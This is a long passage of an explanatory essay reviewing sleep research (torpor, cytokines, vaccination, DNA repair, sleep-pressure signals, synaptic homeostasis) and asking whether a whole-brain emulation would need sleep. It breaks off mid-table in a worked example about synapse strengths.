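Vyazovskiy, Palchykova and colleagues (2017), in *Different Effects of Sleep Deprivation and Torpor on EEG Slow-Wave Characteristics*, recorded the EEG of eight Djungarian hamsters after bouts of daily torpor. In the first hour, slow-wave activity in NREM sleep was 44.5% higher than in the same hour of a day without torpor. The longer and colder the torpor had been, the larger the increase. Four hours of enforced waking raised slow-wave activity by 114%. The waves had steeper slopes after enforced waking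 but not after torpor. Steeper slopes suggest that neurons were switching between firing and silence more nearly in unison. Vyazovskiy and colleagues concluded that sleep helps the brain recover from both conditions, though the two affect the brain differently.

Ground squirrels complicate this account. They hibernate for days at a time and warm up every week or so. In *How did I come to sleep research and stay there?* (2024), the Stanford biologist Craig Heller withdraws an earlier proposal that they were "waking up to sleep" because torpor had left them short of it. Later work in Heller's laboratory showed that the strength of the slow waves after torpor depended on how cold the brain had been, not on how long the torpor had lasted. If the waves reflected a need for sleep, squirrels kept awake through the three or four hours when the waves normally appear should have made them up later,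 but they did not.

Heller's group found a different explanation in the squirrels' neurons. During hibernation at 5°C, the neurons' branches shrank by 20 to 28%, and a measure of intact synapses, the connections between neurons, fell by 60%. Both changes reversed within two to three hours of warming. Heller suspected that the loss of incoming signals left neurons in a state that favours slow waves. On this account, the waves accompany the brain's reconnection and are not a sign of sleep debt.

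The species may really differ. *The relationship between fasting-induced torpor, sleep, and wakefulness in laboratory mice* reports that hamsters kept awake after torpor showed a further rise in sleep pressure, unlike the squirrels, while mice mostly stay awake, possibly because they expect food. Temperature also makes the recordings hard to compare. Electrical recordings go flat below a brain temperature of about 10°C, according to *Turn it off and on again*, so a deeply torpid brain cannot be producing the activity of NREM sleep. Whichever explanation is right, the deep sleep that follows torpor cannot be for saving energy, because the animal has just saved far more than sleep could.

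### An emulation's electricity bill

An emulation would run on electricity, which its operators might well want to save. The 161 calories a person saves by sleeping through the night come to about 0.19 kilowatt-hours, which costs a few cents. Sleep might not save an emulation even that much. A program that recalculates every neuron at every time step does the same work whether the neurons are firing or silent. Hardware that uses energy only when a neuron fires would save some energy during OFF periods.

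Pausing the program would save much more energy. The operators could store the emulation's state, switch off the processors and later resume from the same point. Like an animal in perfect torpor, a paused emulation would use almost no energy. But it would also get none of the benefits that depend on activity in the sleeping brain, so it would be as sleepy when it resumed as when it stopped.

The energy-allocation hypothesis gives an emulation little more reason to sleep. An animal has to divide its tasks between waking and sleep because it has one body and limited food. Engineers could add processors to check for errors and make backups while the emulated person was awake. Extra processors would not help if two tasks had to change the same simulated synapses at the same time. Whether learning creates such a conflict is a question about computation, not energy.

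An emulation at level 6 of Sandberg and Bostrom's scale would include the concentrations of fuel molecules, which could run down during simulated waking. Some researchers think that sleep refills the brain's energy stores, an idea that *Sleep function* calls attractive but short of experimental support. Even if this idea is right, the emulation's builders could hold the concentrations at healthy values. They would need to check what else depended on the changes, since a drop in fuel may be one way the brain registers sleepiness.

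### How infection makes animals sleep

People with an infection often feel sleepy, partly because of their immune response. Cells that detect bacteria or viruses release signalling proteins called cytokines, which cause fever and inflammation. Two of them, interleukin-1 (IL-1) and tumour necrosis factor (TNF), also promote NREM sleep. When researchers inject moderate doses of either into the brains of rabbits or rats, the animals spend more time in NREM sleep over the next several hours and have larger slow waves. Very high doses disturb sleep instead.

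The immune proteins IL-1 and TNF also affect sleep in animals that have no infection. Drugs that block either protein reduce ordinary NREM sleep and weaken the rebound after sleep loss. In one proposed mechanism, busy neurons release ATP, the molecule that carries energy within cells, and nearby glial cells respond by releasing IL-1 and TNF. These proteins then act on neurons and on other sleep-promoting chemicals. The effect can be local, since applying TNF to the cortex on one side of a rat's brain makes slow waves larger on that side.

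Removing immune cells from the brain can make an animal sleep more. In *Contrasting contribution of resident and repopulated brain macrophages in sustaining sleep-wake circuitry*, researchers used a drug to clear mice of microglia, the brain's resident immune cells, along with related cells at the brain's borders. NREM sleep rose by almost a third during the night, when mice are normally active. The mice still slept more after sleep deprivation. The extra night-time sleep remained after the cells grew back. Microglia are an important source of TNF, which promotes sleep, but they must also do other things that help mice stay awake, and the drug removed all of their effects at once.

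### Sleep and the response to vaccines

If infection makes animals sleep, perhaps sleep helps them fight infection. Researchers can test this safely in people with vaccines, because they can choose when to expose the immune system to something new and then measure the antibodies it makes.

In *Sleep enhances the human antibody response to hepatitis A vaccination*, Tanja Lange and colleagues vaccinated 19 people at nine in the morning. One group slept normally that night, and the other stayed awake until nine the following evening. Four weeks later, the group that had slept had nearly twice as many antibodies. In *Sleep after vaccination boosts immunological memory*, Lange, Dimitrov and colleagues gave 27 men three doses over 16 weeks, each followed by a night of sleep or a night awake, and tracked them for a year. Sleep doubled the number of helper T cells that recognised the vaccine. These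 cells coordinate the body's response when it meets the same infection again.

In trials of influenza vaccines, the effects of sleep loss faded sooner. *Psychological and Behavioral Predictors of Vaccine Efficacy* describes one in which young men spent four hours a night in bed for six nights and received the vaccine after the fourth. Ten days later they had fewer antibodies than men who had slept normally, and *Objectively measured peri-vaccination sleep does not predict COVID-19 breakthrough infection* reports that they had less than half as many. The difference had gone by three to four weeks. *A Narrative Review on How Timing Matters* describes another trial, in which men who missed a night's sleep after an H1N1 influenza vaccine had about 60% fewer antibodies on day five but normal levels by day 17.

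*A meta-analysis of the associations between insufficient sleep duration and antibody response* (Spiegel, Rey and colleagues, 2023) is the best summary of this evidence. It combined seven studies of influenza and hepatitis vaccines, four experimental and three observational, and expressed the results as effect sizes, where 0 means no difference and researchers usually call 0.8 or more large.

| Short sleep, and who was studied | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
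|---|---|---|
| Measured objectively, all adults (304 people) | 0.79 | 0.40 to 1.18 |
| Measured objectively, men | 0.93 | 0.54 to 1.33 |
| Measured objectively, women | 0.42 | −0.49 to 1.32 |
| Reported by participants, all adults (504 people) | 0.29 | −0.04 to 0.63 |

The interval for women includes both no effect and an effect as large as the one in men, so there were too few data to tell whether sleep loss weakens women's antibody response. The researchers compared the overall effect with how antibodies fade after the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine. They estimated that poor sleep would reduce protection by about as much as two months of fading, according to the University of Chicago's *Not getting enough sleep can dilute antibody response to vaccination, study finds*.

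A later study of a COVID-19 vaccine did not find this loss. Brouwers, Çobanoğlu and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of sleep and shift work on the primary immune response*, followed 24 day workers and 21 night-shift workers after a first dose of the Moderna vaccine. On the two days after the injection, the night workers slept a median of 342 and 318 minutes, compared with 431 and 415 for the day workers. The two groups' antibody levels did not differ, and the night workers' T cells responded more strongly after 28 days. The team had hoped to recruit 50 people for each group, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The night workers also still slept a median of more than five hours, while several earlier trials had kept people awake all night.

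A large study with wearable trackers found that how much people slept around their vaccination did not predict whether they later caught COVID-19. Together, the trials are good evidence that severe sleep loss weakens the early antibody response in men, but it is much less certain whether sleep loss makes people more likely to fall ill.

Defence against infection fails the first part of the test because an emulation never meets germs. This applies even to immune memory, which Lange and colleagues' results suggest sleep strengthens. Immune memory is a form of learning, but it consists of learning to recognise particular germs. Malicious software could infect the computer an emulation runs on, but nothing in human sleep protects against that.

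### DNA damage in waking neurons

DNA breaks during a cell's normal activity. The most serious kind of break is a double-strand break, which cuts both strands of the molecule. Many cells can divide and replace their neighbours, but most neurons have to last a lifetime, so they depend heavily on repair.

In 2019, David Zada and colleagues at Bar-Ilan University in Israel tested whether sleep helps neurons repair their DNA. They used zebrafish larvae, which are transparent enough to show the inside of a living neuron under a microscope. They labelled the chromosomes with a fluorescent marker and tracked them with time-lapse imaging. While the fish were awake, the chromosomes in their neurons hardly moved and double-strand breaks accumulated. During sleep, the chromosomes moved about twice as much and the number of breaks fell. The change did not occur in two other types of cell. When the researchers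 used drugs to prevent sleep, the breaks remained. They proposed that the movement gives repair proteins better access to damaged DNA. *Sleep and circadian regulation of DNA repair and retrotransposons* (Rajhans, Kye and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work.

In 2021 the team reported that Parp1, a protein that detects broken DNA and starts its repair, may link the damage to the urge to sleep. Its activity rose when the fish went without sleep. Raising the amount of Parp1 made the larvae sleep more, and blocking it reduced both sleep and DNA repair. Six hours of sleep were enough to reduce the damage. In mice, blocking Parp1 made NREM sleep shorter and shallower. Rajhans and colleagues describe other work in which exploring a new environment increased double-strand breaks in the mouse cortex, and sleep brought them back to their starting level.

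These experiments go further than most in this field because the team changed the DNA damage and the repair protein as well as observing them. They show that DNA damage can promote sleep and that sleep can speed repair, but not how much an animal is harmed by going without that repair for years. One fish seems to do surprisingly well without it.

The Mexican tetra lives in rivers and in dark caves. Its cave populations sleep for as little as one to two hours a day, compared with six to ten for the surface fish. In *Elevated DNA damage without signs of aging in the short-sleeping Mexican cavefish*, Lloyd, Xia and colleagues (2025) found higher levels of a marker of double-strand DNA breaks in three regions of the cavefish brain. They also exposed larvae to ultraviolet light, which damages DNA. Surface fish then slept more for up to three hours, but cavefish slept the same amount as before.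 Lior Appelbaum, who led the zebrafish work, was a co-author.

Cavefish cells were also worse at repairing DNA. The researchers damaged a ring of DNA carrying the gene for a fluorescent protein and put it into cells from both populations. A cell glows more when it repairs more of this DNA. Surface-fish cells reached about 49% of the glow of cells given undamaged DNA, while cavefish cells reached only 22%.

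The team then compared fish about one year old with fish aged seven to eight. In surface fish, the activity of many genes in the brain, gut, heart, liver and muscle had changed with age, but far fewer genes showed such changes in cavefish. Lloyd and colleagues conclude that cavefish have become resilient to the long-term effects of damage and lost sleep.

The cavefish are a less direct counterexample than they seem. They live in the dark, so they may have lost some defences against ultraviolet damage because they no longer needed them. Their extra DNA damage might then come from poor repair as much as from short sleep. The team measured DNA damage in the brains of six-day-old larvae, and did not show that it persists into the adults whose gene activity they compared. Changes in gene activity are also only a proxy for ageing, and the team could not compare lifespans because the fish can live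 for more than 20 years. Cavefish also still sleep, and they make up lost sleep.

Still, the study weakens the argument that animals need long sleep to keep DNA damage from aging them. Cells also do some of their maintenance during waking. *Rest, Repair, Repeat* (Ullern, Schnur and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that sleep loss may increase autophagy, the process by which cells break down and recycle damaged parts. DNA repair might similarly continue during waking, with sleep speeding it up.

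An emulation has no DNA to break. The files that describe it could become corrupted, but error-correcting memory fixes most faults, and operators could repair the rest from a backup. Even an emulation at level 7, which tracks gene activity, could leave out the breaks and any sleepiness that Parp1 causes in response to them. But some breaks may be useful, because enzymes in active neurons cut DNA near certain genes involved in learning, which helps those genes switch on quickly. Builders who left out these cuts would have to make sure the genes still switched on at the right times.

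### The double role of TNF

TNF raises a more serious version of the same difficulty. If the builders of a detailed emulation set every cytokine to zero, reasoning that a brain with no germs needs no immune system, they would eliminate fever, inflammation and probably some sleepiness, but they would also damage a mechanism that keeps neurons responsive.

A neuron has thousands of synapses, and learning constantly changes their strength. If too many become weak, or if the neurons that feed them fall quiet, the neuron may stop firing and drop out of the network. Neurons counteract this by synaptic scaling. When a neuron's activity stays low for a day or so, all of its excitatory synapses become stronger by about the same factor:

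new strength = *s* × old strength

If two synapses have strengths of 2 and 6 and *s* is 1.5, scaling changes their strengths to 3 and 9. The neuron now fires more easily, but the second synapse is still three times as strong as the first. If the relative strengths of a neuron's synapses store memories, scaling restores the neuron's activity without erasing those memories.

In 2006 David Stellwagen and Robert Malenka showed that this strengthening depends on TNF. They silenced neurons in a dish for two days with a toxin, and the synapses grew stronger. When they added a molecule that soaked up TNF, or used cells from mice without the TNF gene, the synapses did not strengthen. They traced the TNF to glial cells by mixing cells from different mice. TNF makes neurons put more receptors on their surface for glutamate, the main excitatory neurotransmitter, so each incoming signal has a larger effect.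 Scaling in the other direction, which weakens synapses after too much activity, did not need TNF.

The effect also appears in living animals. If a young mouse has one eye closed for several days, its visual cortex normally responds less to that eye and then more to the open one. In 2008, Megumi Kaneko and colleagues found that in mice without TNF, the response to the closed eye weakened but the response to the open eye did not grow stronger. An emulated person without TNF might have a similar problem after losing an eye or a simulated limb, because parts of the brain that had lost their usual input could not become more sensitive to the input that remained.

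How easily the builders could avoid this depends on the level of detail. A level 4 emulation has no TNF to delete. Its builders would write a rule that compares each neuron's average firing with a target and multiplies the strengths of its synapses accordingly. If that rule matched what real neurons do, it would already include the effect of TNF. The danger is greater at level 7, where TNF is one protein among thousands and the builders may classify it as immune.

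At that level, the builders might try to fix TNF at a normal value instead of removing it. If TNF rises when neurons fall quiet and that rise triggers synapses to strengthen, a constant level would remove the trigger. But Celeste Steinmetz and Gina Turrigiano reported in 2010 that synapses began to strengthen normally during the first hours of silence even when TNF was blocked, and lost the ability only after going without it for longer. This suggests that TNF keeps synapses able to scale, while something else triggers the scaling. If so, a constant level might be enough.

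The effect on sleep would be harder to separate. To make an emulation that never felt sleepy, builders would have to remove TNF's effect on sleep but keep its effect on synapses, and the two may overlap. *Sleep function* reports that changes in the connections between neurons are linked to the mechanisms that regulate sleep, and TNF takes part in both. If TNF promotes slow waves partly by changing synapses, builders could not remove one effect and leave the other fully intact.

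Any network that learns by changing the strength of its connections has to keep its activity within a workable range. An emulation would therefore need synaptic scaling or something equivalent, even with no germs or immune cells. Whether it would also need to sleep depends on whether a brain can make these adjustments while awake, which is the central dispute over synaptic renormalization.

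## The signal that makes a brain sleepy

An emulation might feel sleepy even if it didn't need to sleep, because sleepiness comes from a signal inside the brain. Candidates for the physical signal behind *H*, the sleep pressure in the two-process model, include a by-product of energy use, chemical tags on synaptic proteins, and damage to the fats in cell membranes. A scan detailed enough to copy the brain's wiring could still miss all of them.

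### Adenosine and caffeine

The classic candidate is adenosine, which cells produce when they break down ATP for energy. Some of it passes into the space between cells, where it builds up while an animal is awake and its neurons are using a lot of energy. *Sleep, Plasticity and the Pathophysiology of Neurodevelopmental Disorders* reviews experiments on cats and rats in which researchers used fine probes to sample the fluid between brain cells. Adenosine rose during waking in the basal forebrain, a region that helps keep animals awake, and fell there during recovery sleep. Infusing adenosine into the same region made the animals sleep more, though it is less clear whether infusing it elsewhere in the brain has this effect. Evidence from people is scarce, and *Intracerebral Adenosine During Sleep Deprivation* mentions only one study that used such a probe in a human brain.

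Caffeine blocks the receptors that adenosine acts on. According to *The Caffeinated Brain Part 2*, it also weakens slow waves during sleep, as expected if adenosine carries part of sleep pressure. Someone who drinks coffee after a bad night feels more alert but has not recovered any of the lost sleep. Caffeine helps sleep-deprived people maintain their physical and mental performance, so the signal itself probably causes some of the impairment that follows lost sleep. An emulation without the signal would avoid that part of the impairment.

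### Phosphorylation and the *Sleepy* mouse

A second candidate is phosphorylation, the attachment of phosphate groups to proteins, which can change what the proteins do. Enzymes called kinases attach the groups, and others called phosphatases remove them.

The best evidence began with a screen of more than 8,000 randomly mutated mice for abnormal sleep, described in *Phosphorylation Hypothesis of Sleep*. Researchers found a strain with unusually long NREM sleep, which they named *Sleepy*. These mice make a shortened version of a kinase called SIK3. The missing stretch includes a site where another enzyme, PKA, normally inhibits SIK3, and altering that site alone lengthens sleep. The effect does not depend on abnormal development. In *Somatic Genetics Analysis of Sleep in Adult Mice*, removing the same stretch of the gene from the brains of adult mice made them resemble *Sleepy* mice, and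 disrupting the mutant gene in adult *Sleepy* mice reversed their excessive sleep.

A sleep-deprived mouse has a strong need for sleep and has also been awake for a long time, and either might explain a change in its brain. *Sleepy* mice help separate the two because they have a strong need for sleep even though they sleep more than other mice. Wang and colleagues compared *Sleepy* mice with sleep-deprived normal mice and found 80 proteins whose phosphorylation rose with sleep need in both groups. Most of these proteins work at synapses. *Nuts and bolts of the salt-inducible kinases (SIKs)* reports that phosphorylation and slow-wave activity fell in both groups when the team injected a drug that blocks SIK3 and its relatives into the brain.

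Sleepiness can't simply be the total amount of phosphate on these proteins, though. *The multiple roles of salt-inducible kinases in regulating physiology* compares Wang's data with a second dataset from mouse synapses and finds that the proteins are similar but the phosphorylated sites differ. In flies, *Active zone plasticity couples sleep need to presynaptic hypophosphorylation* links greater sleep need to less phosphorylation on the sending side of synapses.

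Changes in phosphorylation might also be part of the harm that sleep prevents. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep prevents brain phosphoproteome disruption to safeguard survival*, kept mice awake by housing them in cages with about six millimetres of water on the floor. Half died within about 108 hours. The team scored the mice's condition and moved some back to dry cages. About 5% of those with good scores died, compared with 93% of those with bad scores, although both groups had spent the same time in the water. Mice likely to recover had almost the same pattern of brain phosphorylation as rested mice, but in those likely to die, about a fifth of the roughly 29,000 phosphorylated protein fragments had changed.

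A dying brain could show such changes for many reasons, but Ma and colleagues also found stronger evidence. Interfering with kinases or phosphatases in the brain altered both the animals' sleep and how soon they reached the point of no return. Eighty minutes of sleep a day delayed that point and restored the normal pattern. If the same synaptic proteins both signal the need for sleep and are harmed by lack of it, the brain may partly be measuring the wear that learning and signalling put on synapses. An emulation might have an equivalent of that wear.

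### Electron leak in the fruit fly

The most complete account of a sleep signal concerns about two dozen neurons in the fruit fly that send their fibres to a structure called the dorsal fan-shaped body. Activating them puts a fly to sleep. In *Mitochondrial origins of the pressure to sleep*, Sarnataro, Velasco and colleagues (2025) compared gene activity in the brains of rested flies and flies kept awake for 12 hours overnight. In the sleep-control neurons, the activity of 122 genes had changed. The genes that became more active were almost all involved in making ATP in mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy. The team did not find this pattern in the rest of the brain.

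Mitochondria take electrons from food and pass them along a chain of proteins to oxygen. The energy this releases pumps protons across a membrane, and the protons flow back through an enzyme that makes ATP. If the cell is using little ATP, protons accumulate and electrons back up in the chain. More electrons then leak out early and react with oxygen to form reactive oxygen species, which damage other molecules.

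The sleep-control neurons are especially prone to a surplus of electrons while a fly is awake. Dopamine inhibits them, so they fire less and use less ATP, but the fly is still eating and electrons keep arriving. After a night without sleep, these neurons contained about 1.2 times as much ATP as they did in rested flies. Neurons that relay smells showed no such rise. In the sleep-control neurons, then, sleepiness comes from a supply of electrons that exceeds the demand for ATP, not from a shortage of fuel.

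### How the neurons record the damage

The leaked electrons last only briefly, so the neurons need a more durable record to register a whole day awake. Rorsman, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep pressure accumulates in a voltage-gated lipid peroxidation memory*, traced that record to a potassium channel called Shaker. Reactive oxygen species break up the fats in membranes, and some of the fragments react with Hyperkinetic, a protein attached to the channel. The reaction switches a small helper molecule held by Hyperkinetic from one of its two states to the other, where it stays until the neuron fires. Each channel therefore stores one bit, and the share of switched channels records the amount of recent damage. The more channels have switched, the more readily the neuron fires, and its firing promotes sleep and resets the channels.

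The team tested the storage by using blue light to generate reactive oxygen in the neurons for nine minutes. The channels then took longer to shut off, and the change lasted at least 20 minutes while the team held the neurons' voltage steady. Simulating firing at ten pulses a second for 20 minutes erased the change.

In its simplest form, this mechanism implies an equation for the share of switched channels, *f*:

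d*f*/d*t* = *a*(1 − *f*) − *bf*

Here *a* is the rate at which damaged fats switch the channels, and *b* is the rate at which firing resets them. If *b* is close to zero while the fly is awake, *f* rises along the same curve as *H* in the two-process model, with *R* = 1/*a*. If *a* is close to zero during sleep, *f* falls along the model's curve for sleep, with *F* = 1/*b*. Many mechanisms would produce such curves, and nobody yet knows how long the fly's channels take to fill up. But the equation shows how a chemical record in a cell could serve as *H*, and it helps predict what would happen to an emulation that lacked one of the terms.

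### Changing the flow of electrons

If surplus electrons cause sleepiness, removing them should reduce sleep and adding more should increase it. The Oxford laboratory behind these studies tried both.

The researchers gave the neurons a sea squirt enzyme that passes surplus electrons to oxygen, making harmless water, and the flies' ordinary need for sleep fell. Rorsman and colleagues also used the enzyme in mutant flies that sleep too much because they clear fragments of damaged fat poorly, and it brought their sleep back towards normal.

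Sarnataro and colleagues next made the neurons produce extra uncoupling proteins, which let protons flow back across the membrane without making ATP. The electron transport chain can then pass more electrons to oxygen, so fewer are left over. These flies slept less too.

For the opposite test, the team equipped the neurons' mitochondria with a proton pump that runs on light. An hour of green light powered the production of ATP, so the neurons needed fewer electrons from food to make it, and the flies slept more. This is the most striking of the three results because, if sleepiness came from a lack of energy, the extra energy should have kept the flies awake.

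The uncoupling and light experiments would probably change the amount of ATP as well as the leak, and ATP can itself make some neurons more excitable, so it is unclear from them which change affected the neurons. The work on Hyperkinetic helps with this ambiguity. In the mutants that cleared damaged fats poorly, removing Hyperkinetic from the sleep-control neurons returned sleep to normal, as expected if the neurons were responding to the damage.

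The shape of the mitochondria also affects sleep. They broke into smaller pieces after sleep loss. When Sarnataro and colleagues broke them up artificially, flies slept less and no longer made up for lost sleep. When the researchers fused the mitochondria, flies slept more. Making the same changes in two other types of neuron had no effect on sleep.

### Slow waves that put flies to sleep

To cause sleep, the neurons must pass their signal to the rest of the brain. Hasenhuetl, Sarnataro and colleagues (2026), in *A half-center oscillator regulates sleep pressure*, found that some of them alternate between bursts of firing and silence, usually every one to five seconds. The groups on the left and right sides of the brain inhibit each other, so they take turns firing. Their slow waves grew stronger over a night of sleep deprivation and took 12 to 24 hours to return to normal.

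The team then reproduced this rhythm by making the neurons sensitive to light and flashing light at them in half-second bursts. The flies slept more. The same number of flashes, spread evenly over time, had less effect or none. Per flash, a rapid burst every two seconds, close to the neurons' natural rhythm, increased sleep the most. Bursts more than five seconds apart did not increase sleep. When the team blocked the release of glutamate, the chemical these neurons use to inhibit others, the slow waves weakened and the flies slept less, both on ordinary days and after sleep deprivation.

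When Driessen and colleagues imposed OFF periods on awake mice, the pattern of firing also mattered more than the amount. But the fly's slow waves are not equivalent to the mouse's. One small circuit produces the fly's waves all day, including when the fly is walking, and their strength seems to signal how much sleep the fly needs.

Some researchers doubt that these neurons control sleep at all. The genetic tool most laboratories used to reach them also affects sleep-promoting cells in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of the spinal cord, and two studies concluded that the fan-shaped body has no role in sleep. Jones, Holder and colleagues (2025), in *The dorsal fan-shaped body is a neurochemically heterogeneous sleep-regulating center in Drosophila*, built a more selective tool and found that the neurons do promote sleep, though they need stronger stimulation than the nerve-cord cells.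 Hasenhuetl and colleagues, who also used selective tools, attribute one of the negative results to constant stimulation, which can stop the neurons from firing properly. Jones and colleagues think that neurons using acetylcholine are especially important, but Hasenhuetl and colleagues detected no acetylcholine release. The evidence now favours a role in sleep, and the uncoupling and light-pump experiments are fairly safe from the original objection because they used a tool that leaves out the nerve-cord cells.

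### From flies to mammals

Sarnataro and colleagues suggest that sleep, like ageing, may be "an inescapable consequence of aerobic metabolism", the use of oxygen to release energy from food. They point out that small mammals use more oxygen per gram of body weight than large ones, die younger and spend more of their lives asleep. People with mitochondrial disease often feel overwhelmingly tired. In mice, the neurons that control hunger also change their activity as their mitochondria split and fuse.

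These observations fit the proposal but don't test it. Small mammals differ from large ones in many ways besides their metabolism, and people with faulty mitochondria could be tired because their cells make too little ATP, which is nearly the reverse of the problem in the fly. Mammals do have some of the same machinery. Rorsman and colleagues put a mouse version of the channel and its partner protein into cultured human cells, where the channel stored and lost its record much as the fly's does. Mice lacking a similar channel have less NREM sleep, according to *Functions and Mechanisms of Sleep*.

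Nobody has found a group of mammalian neurons that uses this machinery to control sleep. In *Neurobiology of mitochondrial dynamics in sleep*, a review published a month after the fly study, Sarnataro (2025) notes that the fly's neurons are the only ones known in which the splitting and fusing of mitochondria can increase or decrease sleep. Several days of restricted sleep made mitochondria larger in the cortex of young mice, whereas sleep loss fragmented them in the fly's sleep-control neurons. The changes in mice could be side effects of a long time awake. When Ma and colleagues gave sleep-deprived mice melatonin, which removes reactive oxygen species, it did not help them survive. This result counts against oxidative damage being the whole reason mammals sleep, although melatonin is only one antioxidant, and what kills a mouse after four days without sleep may not be what makes it sleepy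 after one.

Calling sleep "inescapable" is too strong even for flies, since adding a single enzyme reduced their need for it. The heart also depends on oxygen, yet it beats all night. Tissue that uses oxygen needs some protection from leaking electrons, but that does not explain why an animal must lose awareness of its surroundings to get it.

### What a meter of metabolic stress can show

Even if the same mechanism operates in people, it would not settle what sleep is for. The urge to breathe comes mainly from a buildup of carbon dioxide, but breathing also supplies the oxygen we need to live. Carbon dioxide works as a signal because, in ordinary air, it builds up as the body's oxygen runs down. Electron leak could work the same way. It increases with time awake, as do the strengthening of synapses and the backlog of new memories, so an animal that slept in response to the leak would deal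 with those as well.

Some evidence suggests that the leak matters in its own right. After sleep deprivation, Rorsman and colleagues found fewer of the most easily damaged fats throughout the fly brain, not just in the sleep-control neurons. They caution that they measured the loss of these fats, not a buildup of their breakdown products. *A neuron–glia lipid metabolic cycle couples daily sleep to mitochondrial homeostasis* reports that fat droplets accumulate in the fly's glial cells after waking, which fits the idea that neurons pass damaged fats to glia. Sarnataro and colleagues regard the sleep-control neurons as an early warning system that exaggerates a problem many neurons share. But they accept that sleep probably gained other functions later, including adjusting synapses and consolidating memory.

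A more decisive experiment would protect every neuron in a fly from electron leak, keep the fly awake, and look for harm. If the fly learned and survived as well as a rested one, dealing with the leak would be much of what its sleep is for, but if it still suffered, the leak would be mainly a signal for something else. *The Perilipin Homologue, Lipid Storage Droplet 2, Regulates Sleep Homeostasis* (Thimgan, Suzuki and colleagues, 2010) reports that starved flies can stay awake without the usual sleepiness or learning problems. This hints at the first outcome, though starvation changes much else in a fly.

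Other work suggests that the brain gauges its need for sleep from its synapses. *Frontal synaptic plasticity* discusses how Sawada and colleagues developed a tool to strengthen synapses in mice and found that synaptic strength in the frontal cortex regulates how much mice sleep. The brain could well use several signals at once, some metabolic and some tied to learning.

### An emulation with the signal missing, frozen or simulated

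The circuits that switch a brain between waking and sleep are part of its wiring, so a good emulation would include them. In the fly, maps of the connections already show the mutual inhibition between the two sides of this switch. In people, the corresponding switch lies mainly in the hypothalamus. But a map of connections does not include mitochondria that leak electrons, so the emulated circuit would lack that input unless the builders supplied it.

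If the input were missing, *a* would be zero in the equation for the fly's channels, so *f* would fall to zero and stay there. The emulated person would seldom or never feel sleepy. If the person's synapses still needed sleep, the synapses would keep deteriorating and the person would have no warning, much as if they had taken a dose of caffeine that never wore off.

Flies with a faulty Hyperkinetic gene come closest to this condition. They sleep less than other flies but still sleep, so other signals must remain. *Sleep benefits different stages of memory in Drosophila* describes a test in which such flies learned to avoid the heated half of a chamber but soon forgot. Lack of sleep may have caused the forgetting, or the faulty channels may have disturbed memory directly, since many other neurons have them too.

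A frozen signal is easier to create by accident. Anyone building a level 5 emulation, which includes ion channels, would have to specify how quickly each type of channel shuts off. In Rorsman's experiment, the fast part of that process took 5.8 milliseconds before exposure to blue light and 8.2 afterwards, while the slow part went from 35 to 59. If the builders took their values from a sleepy brain and treated them as constants, the emulation would be permanently sleepy.

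The two-process model suggests what would happen if the emulation's sleep pressure were frozen. This example uses the model's standard thresholds, 0.67 for falling asleep and 0.17 for waking, and assumes that the daily clock moves each of them up and down by 0.1. With the pressure frozen at 0.7, the emulation would fall asleep on the first evening, when the upper threshold dropped below 0.7, and would never wake, because the lower threshold never rises above 0.27. At 0.2, it would wake in the morning and never sleep again. At 0.4, it would reach neither threshold, so it would stay in whichever state it started in.

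A real brain would probably be less rigid, because it has several signals and a loud noise can wake it. *Sleepy* mice, whose sleep need is always high, still wake up every day. An emulation with a frozen signal might resemble these mice, sleeping for a long time without ever becoming rested.

The remaining option is to simulate the signal. Builders could model the whole sequence from electrons to damaged fats to channels, or keep a running value of *H* and adjust the excitability of the sleep-control neurons to match. *A unified framework to model synaptic dynamics during the sleep–wake cycle* already does something similar on a small scale. It simulates networks in which the activity of sleep-promoting kinases builds up during waking and brings on slow waves, though its neurons are far more uniform than real ones.

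A simple counter of hours awake would make the emulation sleep at human times whether or not it needed to. Linking *H* to whatever sleep still had to fix, such as excess synaptic strength, would be more useful, because a day of hard learning would then make the emulation sleepier than a day of rest. Builders working in molecular detail would face the same difficulty with SIK3 as with TNF. *Sleep need driven oscillation of glutamate synaptic phenotype* reports that when sleep need is high, SIK kinases also change the activity of genes that shape synapses.

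Operators might even do without sleepiness and start sleep on a schedule by sending bursts of activity into the emulated sleep circuit, as Hasenhuetl and colleagues did with light. Sleep started this way can still be beneficial. When Jones and colleagues activated the fly's sleep-control neurons after training, the sleep that followed turned a short-term memory into a long-term one.

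## Resetting the strength of synapses

A brain learns largely by strengthening the synapses between its neurons, but it can't strengthen them forever. More than two decades ago, Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli, neuroscientists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed that a day of learning leaves synapses stronger on balance, and that sleep then weakens most of them. Their proposal is called the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, and the weakening is called synaptic renormalization. Unlike the need to clear waste or fight infection, the need to weaken synapses could persist in a person running as software, because it comes from the way the brain learns.

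### Why learning would leave synapses too strong

Learning need not make synapses stronger overall, because a neuron could weaken some of its synapses whenever it strengthened others. Neuroscientists have usually assumed that something like this keeps the total strength steady. *Ultrastructural evidence for synaptic scaling across the wake/sleep cycle* (de Vivo, Bellesi and colleagues, 2017) explains why Tononi and Cirelli doubt it. When some of a neuron's inputs regularly arrive together, the neuron can signal the coincidence to the rest of the brain only by firing, and stronger synapses make it more likely to fire. Weaker synapses would keep it silent, which would convey little because cortical neurons fire sparsely and so are silent most of the time.

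Strong synapses are larger than weak ones, so they take up more room and use more energy. These problems are biological, because a computer stores a synaptic strength of 9 in the same amount of memory as a strength of 2. Strong synapses also cause computational problems. A synapse at its maximum strength cannot record anything more, and a neuron whose synapses have all grown strong responds to trivial inputs as readily as to important ones. According to the review *Sleep and protein synthesis-dependent synaptic plasticity*, weakening synapses during sleep would have both biological and computational benefits. It would offset the demands of maintaining large synapses, preserve the network's capacity to store information, and raise the ratio of signal to noise.

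The hypothesis also explains why the brain should weaken synapses during sleep. While an animal is awake, its surroundings determine which of its circuits are active. If the brain used that activity to decide what to weaken, someone who spent a week in a foreign city might forget their way around their own. A sleeping brain is cut off from the senses, so it can activate old and new memories more evenly and take all of them into account when it weakens synapses.

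### A neuron with four synapses

An invented example shows the computational part of the problem. A neuron has four synapses, A to D, with strengths from 0 to 10. It fires when the strengths of the synapses active at the same moment add up to at least 9. All four start the day at 4. An important lesson repeatedly activates A and B together and adds 4 to each, while incidental events activate C and D and add 2 to each.

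| | A, B | C, D | A + B | C + D | Neuron fires for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
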